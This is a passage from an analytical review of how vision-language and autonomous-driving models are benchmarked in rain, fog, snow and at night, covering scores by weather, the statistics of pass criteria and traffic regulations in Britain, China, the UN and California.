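Yan and colleagues also describe a chain of failures, in which a model misjudges what is visible, then misplaces objects and makes unsafe decisions. The scores give this little support, since the rank correlation between visibility and safety scores across the 15 models is only about 0.13. Qwen3-VL 8B, for example, ranked 14th on visibility but third on safety. The chain may still exist within individual scenes, but showing it would require checking whether the same model fails both the visibility and safety questions about the same frame.

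### Scores by weather, and the gain from training

Yan and colleagues report scores by weather for one task, judging how well a single sensor shows an object. The average in the table covers the ten untrained models with usable figures. It leaves out Perception-R1, whose weather scores appear to be a copying error because they are identical to Alpamayo-1.5's and far below Perception-R1's own overall score.

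| | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Dolphins | 50.7 | 48.1 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 39.6 |
| Average of ten untrained models | 37.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| The same, after normal-weather training | 65.4 | 60.4 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
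| The same, after bad-weather training as well | 68.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 65.8 |

Yan and colleagues say that most models do best in normal weather, but only three of these ten did. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in sleet than in normal weather, more likely because the right answers change with the weather than because it saw better in sleet. Objects are fully visible more often on a clear day than in snow, so a model that leans towards answering "partly visible" would score higher in bad weather, and one that leans towards "fully visible" would score lower.

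The training results fit this explanation. Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on normal-weather questions with written reasoning, which raised its scores in normal weather, rain and fog but lowered them in sleet and snow. Reinforcement learning on questions from rain, sleet, snow and fog then raised the sleet score from 38.4% to 66.7%.

It mattered much less for the other abilities:

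| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Visibility | Location | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.7 | 48.9 | 67.5 |
| After normal-weather training | 55.0 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| After bad-weather training as well | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Most of the gain in location and safety came from the normal-weather stage, so the model may mainly have learned to handle this kind of question and the overhead views. The two stages also used different training methods, which makes it hard to say how much of the second stage's gain is due to the weather.

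Within the safety score, the score for judging a path rose from 52% to 99%, while the score for finding the risk rose only from 55% to 61%. The trained model therefore still has the problem that Yan and colleagues found in the other models. Some of the unsafe paths in the benchmark are invented alternatives to the real path, and the model may have learned to recognise invented paths.

The gains also shrank on other datasets. On DriveBench's artificial weather, the trained model beat the untrained one in all 20 comparisons, but by no more than 2.4 points. On real rainy scenes from nuScenes, it scored 1.2 points higher with camera and lidar but 1.6 points lower with the camera alone.

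### Models that wrote the labels and took the test

InternVL3 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B generated the first visibility labels and questions for ObsDriveBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined both. Annotators with PhD-level training then checked every question against the sensor data and corrected errors. Final pass rates ranged from 97.2% to 99.96%. A pass means an annotator accepted an answer after seeing it, which is a weaker test than having them answer independently. This matters most for visibility, because the line between "fully" and "partly" observable is a matter of opinion.

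As with DriveCombo, the three VLMs that helped make the benchmark were also tested on it. Gemini had the highest average of any untrained model on all three abilities, but its score of 54.7% on visibility suggests that any advantage from helping to make the benchmark was limited. InternVL3 38B had no obvious advantage, since it scored lower than the smaller InternVL3 8B on all three averages. It is safest to treat Gemini's lead with suspicion and rely more on comparisons between models that did not help make the benchmark.

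### Grading the steps of a model's reasoning

*AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) grades each step a model takes towards its answer, because a multiple-choice mark doesn't show how the model got there. The benchmark has about 10,000 real images of rain, snow, fog, sandstorms, night, dawn and overcast skies, taken from five driving datasets and the web. Experts wrote the reference answers. For about 5,400 images, the model answers a series of questions, first about what is in the scene, then about how the road users relate to one another, and finally about what the driver should do.

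GPT-4o marks the replies from 1 to 10 on four measures, and the published scores are on a scale of 100. The reasoning score is their average. InternVL3-8B, a general VLM from 2025, had the highest:

| Measure | What GPT-4o judges | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether each step matches the experts' answer | 63.4 |
| Progression | Whether each step follows from the one before | 67.2 |
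| Coherence | Whether the whole chain is consistent | 61.0 |
| Justification | Whether the steps support the final decision | 60.5 |
| Average | | 63.0 |

Only the first measure, accuracy, uses the experts' answers. Suppose a model misses the stop sign in the rain and reasons that it can drive on because there is no sign and no other car is near. This reasoning is logical, but it starts from a mistake. If the model scored 2 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for each of the other measures, its average would be 72.5 out of 100, well above the best model's. Accuracy should therefore count separately.

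Answering step by step raised InternVL3's reasoning score from 42.2 to 63.0. Some of this gain probably comes from the questions, which indicate what to look at next and which the model would not be given in real driving.

InternVL3 also had the best overall average, 57.3, ahead of Qwen2.5-VL at 56.8. The average covers reasoning, basic perception, advanced perception (such as reading text) and relations between objects. All 12 models tested were open general VLMs with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models, even those of that year. When asked whether a particular kind of object was present, the best model was right 63% of the time, although the questions were often about rarer objects.

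In one rainy scene, most models failed to identify a car making a U-turn directly ahead, and one reported a tram that wasn't there. Light fog also misled many models, though people easily recognised it.

As in DriveBench, models can lose marks for answering that they can't see something. Two extra options let a model answer that none of the choices fits or that the object isn't in the picture. Wei, Qiang and colleagues found that newer models tended to choose these options for partly hidden objects, which lost them marks. The older LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT guessed and got about half of these questions right.

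The main results combine all the conditions. A breakdown by weather would be hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the daytime and dawn scenes for dense traffic or complicated roads and the other scenes for their weather. A model might do worse on a clear day because the street was busier.

### Detecting snow and detecting accidents

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) presents AWDB, a set of 509 hand-labelled dashcam-style clips. The clips fall into four groups, based on whether they show snow and whether they show a hazardous event. Open and proprietary VLMs had to describe each clip in a fixed format and report the weather and any hazard.

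The models recognised winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy but detected accidents with only 51% to 79% accuracy. Recognising snow is easy, since a white roadside is enough, and it doesn't show that a model can make out a car sliding towards it through the snow.

Accuracy also doesn't separate missed accidents from false alarms, which have very different consequences for a driver. On 100 clips with an accident and 100 without, a model with 79% accuracy gets 158 right. It could detect every accident but raise 42 false alarms, or raise no false alarms but miss 42 accidents. The first model would brake far too often, and the second would miss too many accidents to work as a warning system. Results for AWDB should therefore give both rates separately for clips with and without snow, because only that comparison would show how much the snow contributes to the errors.

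Awad and colleagues also varied the frame rate of the video shown to the models. The models generally gave better descriptions at five frames per second than at one, especially the open models. A car moving at 8 metres per second travels 8 metres between frames at one frame per second and 1.6 metres at five, so the lower rate can easily miss a short event.

### Real and artificial weather in one benchmark

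Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherReasonSeg*, tested models on both kinds of weather. The model gets a picture and an indirect description, such as "the thing that tells drivers when they may cross", and has to outline the object. If $A$ is the area the model marks and $B$ is the correct area, the score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each area covers 1,000 pixels and they share 500, the score is $500/1500$, or 33%.

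For the artificial part, Du and colleagues added fog, rain and snow, each at three levels, to an existing general dataset. They used a depth map of each picture, so the effect of the weather can vary with distance, unlike in the simple fog formula described earlier. The real part has 35,910 pairs of pictures and descriptions, based on street scenes from ACDC, a dataset recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. The four systems tested come from 2024 and 2025, and none is a driving system. The table gives the average IoU in percent, with artificial weather at its heaviest level.

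| System | Clear | Artificial fog | Artificial rain | Artificial snow | Real fog | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero 7B | 57.5 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 28.9 |
| Seg-R1 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| LISA 7B | 48.7 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 18.9 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
| Grounded SAM | 21.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 23.7 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 11.4 |

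The loss from artificial weather is easy to calculate because the pictures and descriptions are otherwise the same. Seg-Zero lost 7.6 points in heavy fog, 9.7 in rain and 11.8 in snow, which is 13% to 21% of its clear-weather score.

Its scores in real weather are much lower, but how much the weather lowered them is unknown because the real part has no clear-weather pictures. Subtracting the real scores from the clear score in the table wouldn't measure the weather's effect, because the clear score comes from different pictures and descriptions. Grounded SAM, for example, scored higher in real fog than on the clear pictures, though fog can't have helped it.

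Du and colleagues compare the scores on real recordings with those of SAM2, a segmentation model that scored between 74.8% and 82.2%. They conclude that reasoning is the main weakness in bad weather, since a model that only has to outline objects does well. But SAM2 was given the correct location of each object, so it did not have to find them. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of both understanding the description and finding the object. Much of it might exist in clear weather too, since Seg-Zero scored only 57.5% on the clear pictures in the other part.

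They also report that questions about what an object is for were easier than questions about which object meets a need. In real rain, Seg-Zero scored 41.2% on the first kind and 31.8% on the second, on a measure that gives large objects more weight. The gap was only 1.9 points on a measure that counts every picture equally.

Artificial weather may still be good enough for ranking models. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests segmentation models that don't use language, and finds a very strong correlation between their scores on artificially altered images and on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also finds a strong correlation with ACDC for artificial snow alone. In WeatherReasonSeg, Seg-Zero came first in every kind of weather, artificial or real. But a high correlation only means that models which do well on one test tend to do well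 on the other. The losses may still differ in size, and the conditions that cause the largest losses may differ between artificial and real weather.

### Which weather is hardest

In WeatherReasonSeg, heavy artificial snow was harder than heavy artificial rain for all four systems, but real rain was harder than real snow for three of them. Fog was the mildest condition in both the artificial and the real weather. Night was the hardest real condition for three of the four systems. Du and colleagues write that night and fog caused the largest drops in real weather, but their figures support this only for night.

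The order was different in ObsDriveBench, where average scores were lowest in rain and fog, and scores in sleet and snow were close to those in normal weather. ObsDriveBench has no separate scores for night, but Yan and colleagues also tested three models on real night and rain scenes from DriveLMM-o1, a set of driving questions based on nuScenes. All three scored 8 to 10 points lower in rain than at night, although night was harder than rain for most systems in WeatherReasonSeg.

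These results don't support a general ranking of weather conditions by difficulty. Outlining an object at night requires seeing its edges, but a model can answer many questions about a lit city street without seeing them. Datasets also differ in how dense the fog is and which streets they include. To find out whether a model copes with fog, an evaluator has to test it in fog, on the task it will perform, and compare the results with those from clear-weather recordings of similar streets. The test should also record the model's confidence, which current robustness benchmarks largely leave out, according to Mammen and colleagues.

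The table lists the best results on real recordings. For ObsDriveBench, it leaves out the version trained on the benchmark's own questions.

| Benchmark | Conditions | Source of recordings | Task | Best score | Date of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsDriveBench | Normal, rain, sleet, snow, fog; day and night | K-Radar | Questions on visibility, location and safety | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 54.7%, 88.0% and 80.2% | 2024–2026 |
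| DriveLMM-o1 subsets | Night, rain | nuScenes | Driving questions | Yan and colleagues' trained model, with lidar: 74.0% at night, 64.1% in rain | 2025–2026 |
| AD2-Bench | Rain, snow, fog, sandstorm, night, dawn, overcast | Five datasets and the web | Perception, relations and step-by-step reasoning | InternVL3-8B: 57.3 out of 100 | 2023–2025 |
| AWDB | With and without snow | 509 dashcam-style clips | Describing the scene, weather and hazards | 99% for winter weather, 79% for accidents | Published in 2026 |
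| WeatherReasonSeg, real part | Fog, rain, snow, night | ACDC | Outlining a described object | Seg-Zero 7B: from 40.6% in fog to 28.9% at night | 2024–2025 |

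## Following traffic rules in bad weather

Bad weather can hide signs that a driver must still obey. Fog, for example, may keep a camera from detecting a stop sign. Bad weather can also create duties that don't exist on a clear day, such as driving more slowly, leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead and switching on headlights.

A driving model can cope well with bad weather but break traffic rules, or the reverse. For example, it may slow down in fog but miss a stop sign, or detect every sign but follow a lorry as closely on an icy road as on a dry one. Testers therefore need to measure rule-following and weather handling separately, which very few do.

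### Duties that exist only because of the weather

The UK Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice, which courts can take into account. Drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means they can't see farther than 100 metres. They should also drive slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. The Code gives typical stopping distances for dry roads and warns that they at least double on wet roads and can be ten times as long on ice.

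| Speed | Dry | Wet (at least) | Ice (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 12 m | 24 m | 120 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 23 m | 46 m | 230 m |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 53 m | 106 m | 530 m |
| 70 mph (112 km/h) | 96 m | 192 m | 960 m |

The car at the wet junction is travelling at just under 20 mph, 16 metres from the line. By the Code's rule of thumb, a human driver who noticed the sign only at that point might not stop in time. A car that brakes immediately can still stop, because the Code's distances include the driver's reaction time.

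These figures can also be used to estimate a safe speed in fog. If a driver can see 50 metres on a wet road, 30 mph is already close to the limit, because stopping takes at least 46 metres. At 40 mph, stopping takes at least 72 metres.

Chinese law sets numbers instead. The regulations that implement its road traffic safety law limit cars to 30 km/h when fog, rain or snow cuts visibility to less than 50 metres, a rule that Ma and colleagues also give as an example in DriveCombo. Expressways have their own limits:

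| Visibility on an expressway | Maximum speed | Minimum gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 m | 60 km/h | 100 m |
| Under 100 m | 40 km/h | 50 m |
| Under 50 m | 20 km/h | Leave at the nearest exit |

These limits override the 110 km/h minimum speed in the earlier expressway example. In thick fog, a driver in China has to slow to 20 km/h and leave the expressway.

Britain and China need different rule checkers. A car doing 45 km/h on an ordinary wet road with 49 metres of visibility would roughly satisfy a checker based on British stopping distances, but it would be 15 km/h over the Chinese limit. The Chinese rule is easier to program because it depends only on speed and visibility, while the British advice requires the evaluator to decide what counts as stopping "well within" the distance the driver can see.

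### What models know about these duties in words

The DriveQA text questions test how well language models know some of the traffic rules for bad weather. In *Supplementary Material for Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar list scores for questions on headlights and on speed and distance limits. The headlight questions presumably cover night driving as well as rain and fog, and many of the limits are unrelated to weather. The models date from 2024 and received no images.

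| Model | Headlights | Speed and distance limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 65.3% | 36.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.8% | 53.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 88.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning and handbook passages | 100.0% | 76.7% |

Every model did better on questions about headlights than on questions about limits, probably because common sense is enough for many headlight questions, while a limit such as a following distance is a number that the model has to remember. The gap remained after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1 that also used handbook passages and step-by-step reasoning reached 93.6% on headlights but only 72.7% on limits.

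Many driving models also can't switch on headlights, because they output only either a path or commands for steering, throttle and brakes. An evaluator can ask such a model when to use headlights but can't see whether it would use them.

### Sign recognition by weather and time of day

DriveQA also provides some of the little published evidence on whether bad weather keeps a model from seeing a rule that still applies. Wei and colleagues report how accurately VILA-1.5, a 2024 VLM, answered questions about the simulated images in 42 combinations of weather and time of day. They don't say what type of question they asked or whether they had fine-tuned the model, but its average accuracy of 87.2% fits only the fine-tuned version's scores on questions about signs.

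| Weather | Morning | Noon | Sunset | Night | Average of six times of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 88.3 |
| Cloudy | 82.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 |
| Light rain | 91.4 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Medium rain | 85.6 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Heavy rain | 87.8 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Wet road, clear sky | 78.3 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
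| Wet road, cloudy | 84.0 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 |

Rain barely changed the model's score, which was slightly higher in light rain than in clear weather. On a wet road at night, as in the running example, the model scored 87.7%, about one percentage point lower than on a clear night.

Wet roads under a clear sky had the lowest average score. Wei and colleagues attribute this to reflections after rain. The scores for wet roads under cloudy skies partly support this explanation, because scores were about 6 points lower under a clear sky at dawn, in the morning and at noon, but not at night. But at sunset, when a low sun should produce strong reflections, the difference was only 0.2 points.

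Much of the variation may be due to chance. DriveQA has about 5,000 test questions on signs. If they were spread evenly, each combination would have about 120 questions, and its score would be uncertain by about 6 points either way. The difference between two weather averages would be uncertain by about 3.5 points. The drop of 4.9 points from clear weather to wet roads is larger than that, but it is the largest of six comparisons, so it is weak evidence of a real effect. The other differences from clear weather are too small to interpret.

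Location mattered far more. In a separate breakdown by town, average accuracy ranged from 92.6% in one CARLA town to 65.2% in another, while the averages for different times of day stayed within 2.5 points. The town with the lowest score is the most complex and has the most realistic graphics. Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for its low score, because the town with the highest score was also missing from the training data. If a change of scenery can lower accuracy by 27 points, a small loss in simulated rain is weak evidence of performance in real rain.

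The table has no row for fog or snow, so it can't show whether a model would detect a stop sign in fog. It also has no results for a general model without fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues' analysis of weather, light and distance gives no scores by distance, although they say that DriveQA provides insight into sensitivity to distance. Those scores would be especially useful in bad weather, because a model that recognises a sign from 8 metres but not from 16 has much less room to brake.

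### Right of way after dark

Wei and colleagues break down the scores for right-of-way questions by time of day but not by weather. The table gives results for images from the driver's point of view. LLaVA-1.5 and VILA-1.5 are fine-tuned, but GPT-4o is not.

| Model and junction | Dawn | Morning | Noon | Sunset | Twilight | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, T-junction | 63.9 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 52.2 |
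| GPT-4o, crossroads | 50.0 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, T-junction | 62.4 | 66.1 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, crossroads | 57.0 | 49.5 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| VILA-1.5, T-junction | 49.5 | 44.1 | 50.3 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| VILA-1.5, crossroads | 54.3 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o seems to have trouble at T-junctions in twilight, but when it saw T-junctions from above, twilight was its best time of day, at 72.1%. The samples were probably small. For example, its morning score of 49.02% at crossroads matches 25 right answers out of 51. With so few questions, swings of 10 points or more are normal.

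None of the models does consistently worse at night. The scenes are simulated, the cars are brightly coloured, and the question includes their colours, so the model doesn't have to detect an unlit car on a dark road.

### Weather in the scenes but not in the scores

DriveCombo could provide more evidence about whether models follow traffic rules in bad weather, because its scenes cover eight weather conditions and its actions include using low beams, fog lights and hazard lights. But Ma and colleagues report scores by level, country and number of rules, not by weather or action. They say the variety of weather ensures "robustness under different visibility conditions". Variety alone doesn't show this, because a model could fail every foggy scene and still get a decent average score.

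They could publish the missing scores without running new tests, because each scene's description records its weather. The most informative comparison would be between a model's answers from images and its answers from written descriptions, on questions about what drivers must do in bad weather. If a model chose the right speed when the text described the fog but not when it had only the images, it would be able to apply the rule but would be misjudging the visibility.

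Scores by weather still wouldn't measure how much fog harms a model's obedience to ordinary rules. A foggy scene in DriveCombo may have been made foggy to test a rule about fog, so it may differ from a sunny scene in both the weather and the rule tested. To isolate the effect of fog, Ma and colleagues would have to render the same scene in both fog and sun, which CARLA allows.

Closed-loop tests have the same gap. *AppleVLM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drives in CARLA with four cameras and a lidar. The paper calls it a VLM, but it is a VLA in the sense used here because it outputs waypoints. The dataset combines three kinds of light (noon, sunset and night) with seven kinds of weather, but the paper lists only six, from clear skies to heavy rain, and none is fog or snow. The seventh is probably the wet road under a clear sky that DriveQA includes.

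Han and colleagues tested AppleVLM on two sets of CARLA routes, LangAuto and Longest6, and published only averages over all conditions. On Longest6, its better version had a driving score of 60.5. They also introduced a stricter measure, the share of the route that a car completes before its first infraction:

| System on Longest6 | Route completed | Completed before first infraction |
|---|---|---|
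| AppleVLM | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| TransFuser (driving network without language) | 84.1% | 15.3% |

TransFuser drove farther, but it usually broke a rule or hit something early on. If Han and colleagues published this measure separately for clear weather, heavy rain and night, it would come close to showing whether bad weather makes a driving model break rules, though it would still count collisions together with missed signs and lights.

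AppleVLM's lidar could also make the model look more robust to bad weather than it is. CARLA's weather is only visual, so the lidar presumably works as well in a simulated downpour as in sunshine, whereas real rain and fog scatter a lidar's laser pulses. The model depends heavily on this sensor, since removing it cut the driving score in LangAuto from 59.2 to 33.6.

Bench2Drive has only about 10 routes for each weather condition. Even if researchers published the results by weather, a 67% success rate on 10 routes would be uncertain by about 29 percentage points either way. The roads and hazards would also differ between weather conditions.

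No published closed-loop result for a VLM or VLA appears to give separate scores by weather. The first CARLA experiments, in 2017, already reported separate results for weather that the models hadn't seen in training.

### How driving scores can penalise lawful caution

The usual CARLA scores also don't measure whether a car does what traffic rules require in bad weather. They include no penalty for speeding or following too closely, so a car that drives through a downpour at its normal speed loses no points unless it hits something.

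In fog, if the simulated traffic keeps its usual speed, a car that obeys the Chinese limit of 30 km/h will get a low efficiency score on Bench2Drive and may incur the Leaderboard's penalty for slow driving.

Training can also teach a model to ignore the weather. Han and colleagues trained AppleVLM to copy an automated driver. If that driver ignores the weather when it chooses a speed, as PDM-Lite appears to, a model that copies it perfectly will never slow down for rain. A high score would then show that the model had learned this flaw.

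The Highway Code checks that Dagda and colleagues used do become stricter in bad conditions, but their model never drove during the test.

### A test that crosses rules with weather

Only two published tests appear to cover traffic rules in bad weather and report those results separately. DriveQA breaks down its results by weather. Mammen and colleagues added fog and glare to French driving theory questions, which barely changed the scores. Both tests use fixed images, so neither shows whether a car would stop when the rules require it.

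In a hypothetical closed-loop test, an evaluator builds 200 scenes in CARLA, each with a stop sign, and has the same model drive through every scene twice, once in clear weather and once in fog. The road, traffic and starting speed stay the same. A rule checker records whether the car stops at the line.

| | Obeys in fog | Breaks the rule in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys when clear | 145 | 35 | 180 |
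| Breaks the rule when clear | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The compliance rate falls from 90% to 75%, a loss of 15 points. Only the scenes in which the two results differ contribute to the loss:

$$\frac{35 - 5}{200} = 0.15$$

To find the uncertainty, give each scene a value $d$ of 1 if the car fails only in fog, −1 if it fails only when clear, and 0 if the result is the same both times. The average of $d$ is 0.15, and its variance is

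$$\frac{35 + 5}{200} - 0.15^2 = 0.1775$$

The 95% interval then extends on either side of the average by

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.1775}{200}} \approx 0.058$$

The loss is therefore about 15 points, give or take 6, so the true figure probably lies between 9 and 21.

If the evaluator had used 200 clear scenes and 200 different foggy ones, the same compliance rates would have given an uncertainty of 7.3 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 313 scenes in each condition, or 626 drives instead of 400. Pairing helps because a scene that is difficult in any weather affects both results, so its difficulty cancels out when they are compared. It also prevents the more serious error of attributing failures to fog when the foggy scenes happen to have harder junctions.

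To find out why the car failed 35 scenes only in fog, the evaluator could rerun them in fog and supply the sign's identity and position as data, as TrafficSignBench does. If the car then stops, it probably missed the sign the first time. If it still doesn't stop, the problem is in its planning or braking.

Rules that depend on the weather need a different pass criterion, because the right behaviour changes with the conditions. Suppose an evaluator tests a car on 200 stretches of open road, once in clear weather and once in fog with visibility under 50 metres, when the Chinese speed limit is 30 km/h. The car passes a scene only if it drives at a normal speed in clear weather and keeps to 30 km/h in the fog. A car that always crawls or never slows down therefore fails every scene.

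The interval of 6 points assumes that the 200 scenes are independent. If they are ten variations on each of 20 junctions, the real uncertainty could be much larger, because a model that misses a sign at one junction will probably miss it in most variations of that junction. Driving models also vary from run to run, which may explain the five scenes that the car failed only in clear weather. Repeating each drive several times would show how many of the 35 failures in fog are also due to chance.

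## Deciding whether a model has passed

A compliance rate of 75% in fog, as in the hypothetical test above, is clearly too low for a public road, but it is harder to say what rate would be high enough. No benchmark in this field appears to state a pass mark, even though the papers by Lu et al. and Wei et al. both refer to the driving test in their titles. The benchmarks rank models against one another, so even the top model may be unfit to drive.

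### Four possible standards

One option is to require the mark that a learner driver needs. In Britain, that is 43 out of 50 on the multiple-choice part of the theory test, or 86%. This standard is familiar, and licensing authorities already use it. GPT-4o would pass on DriveQA's text questions, where it averaged 92.0% with handbook passages supplied, but fail on IDKB's exam questions, where it scored 53%.

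An exam mark of 86% is acceptable for people only because they must also pass a practical test, and because a person who knows what a stop sign means can usually see one. A model that has only answered questions has not passed a practical test, and it cannot be assumed to see the signs it can explain. An average can also hide a serious weakness, such as GPT-4o's lower results on speed and distance limits.

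A short exam also lets some weak models pass. If a model knows the right answer to 80% of all possible questions, it has about a 19% chance of getting at least 43 out of 50 right. If a developer gives five equally weak versions a fresh exam each, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators can avoid this by testing each model on the whole question bank, which would be too tiring for a person.

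Evaluators could instead require a model to match human drivers on the same items. This allows for flawed questions and for images where nobody could see the answer. The standard would be demanding on DriveCombo, where people got more than 98% right. It would be far too easy in DriveBench's artificial fog, where people got only 5 of 15 right, and GPT-4o would easily beat that score even with no image. A person who can't see through fog can slow down or stop, but a multiple-choice question doesn't measure that.

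A stricter standard is to allow no violations of certain rules, such as those on red lights, stop signs and school buses. This is closest to the law, which sets no acceptable rate of running red lights. It also prevents good driving elsewhere from making up for a dangerous violation, as can happen with a driving score. But the result depends on the length of the test. A model that runs 1% of stop signs has a 61% chance of a clean record over 50 signs but a 5% chance over 300, so an evaluator can make the standard easier to meet by testing less.

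The remaining option is to set a maximum violation rate per encounter, such as one missed stop sign in 1,000, with a stated level of confidence. Someone has to choose that number, and specifying how many red lights a car may run is uncomfortable. But a car that occasionally breaks rules can also pass a zero-violation test of fixed length, which leaves the accepted rate unstated. A maximum rate seems the best choice for simulator tests, provided it applies separately to each important rule and the car must also reach its destination.

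### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car meets $n$ stop signs and obeys them all. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of this clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 encounters without a violation, the true violation rate could still be 1%. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 met 20 stop signs a day, that rate would mean 600 violations a day.

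The table shows roughly how many encounters an evaluator needs to rule out a given violation rate with 95% confidence. If the car breaks the rule once or twice during the test, the evaluator needs more encounters than the table shows.

| Violations in the test | To rule out 1% | To rule out 0.1% | To rule out 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

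Allowing a few violations in a longer test is fairer to good models. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail a test of 300 encounters with no violations allowed about 26% of the time. With 630 encounters and two violations allowed, it would fail only about 3% of the time, while a model right at the limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing. The evaluator has to fix the number of encounters and allowed violations in advance, because extending a test after a bad result or stopping after a good one invalidates the calculation.

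Repeated versions of the same junction also weaken this bound. If a planner had no failures on TrafficSignBench's 200 test scenes for one type of scenario, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.5%. If it always passed or failed all ten versions of a map together, the bound would be about 14%.

A clean record in sunshine is little evidence of how a model will drive in fog, so each kind of weather needs its own tests. Testing all 29 of TrafficSignBench's scenario types in four kinds of weather, with 300 encounters each, would take 34,800 drives, six times the size of its test set. Even if the model never failed, this would only rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher for each combination of scenario and weather.

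Most published models miss any sensible limit by too much for this precision to matter yet. After four rounds of training, AutoVLA still failed to stop at about one stop sign in ten, and a few dozen encounters are enough to detect a failure rate that high.

### What regulators require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their vehicles obey traffic rules. They also have to keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

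The draft rules set no pass mark for obeying traffic law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that they rely on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, instead of a single performance figure. The manufacturer must define the conditions, including weather, in which the system may operate, and the system must recognise when it is about to leave them.

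The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 under the first agreement and GTR No. 26 under the second. Under the first, an approval in one member country is valid in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which doesn't require members to recognize each other's approvals, and each still has to decide how to bring the rules into its own law. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But François Guichard, the secretary of the working party that drafted them, gave the date as January 2027 in an AFP report published by The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. That date fits the first agreement better, because its regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force.

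Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to setting a maximum violation rate. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act gives no number and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation applies to particular places and circumstances, so it could exclude heavy snow, for example. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

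Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits and can restrict or suspend them. The permit rules have also long required manufacturers to list conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, in which their cars can't drive reliably. The notices should produce a useful public record, but nobody can calculate a violation rate from them unless the companies also publish how often their cars encountered situations where the rule applied.

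None of these laws appears to mention exams for VLMs, driving scores or any of the benchmarks described so far. A simulator test could still be part of a safety case under the UN rules, which require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible. A manufacturer would have trouble showing that CARLA is credible for testing braking in rain, because its simulated rain doesn't make the road slippery.

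### Waymo and the school buses

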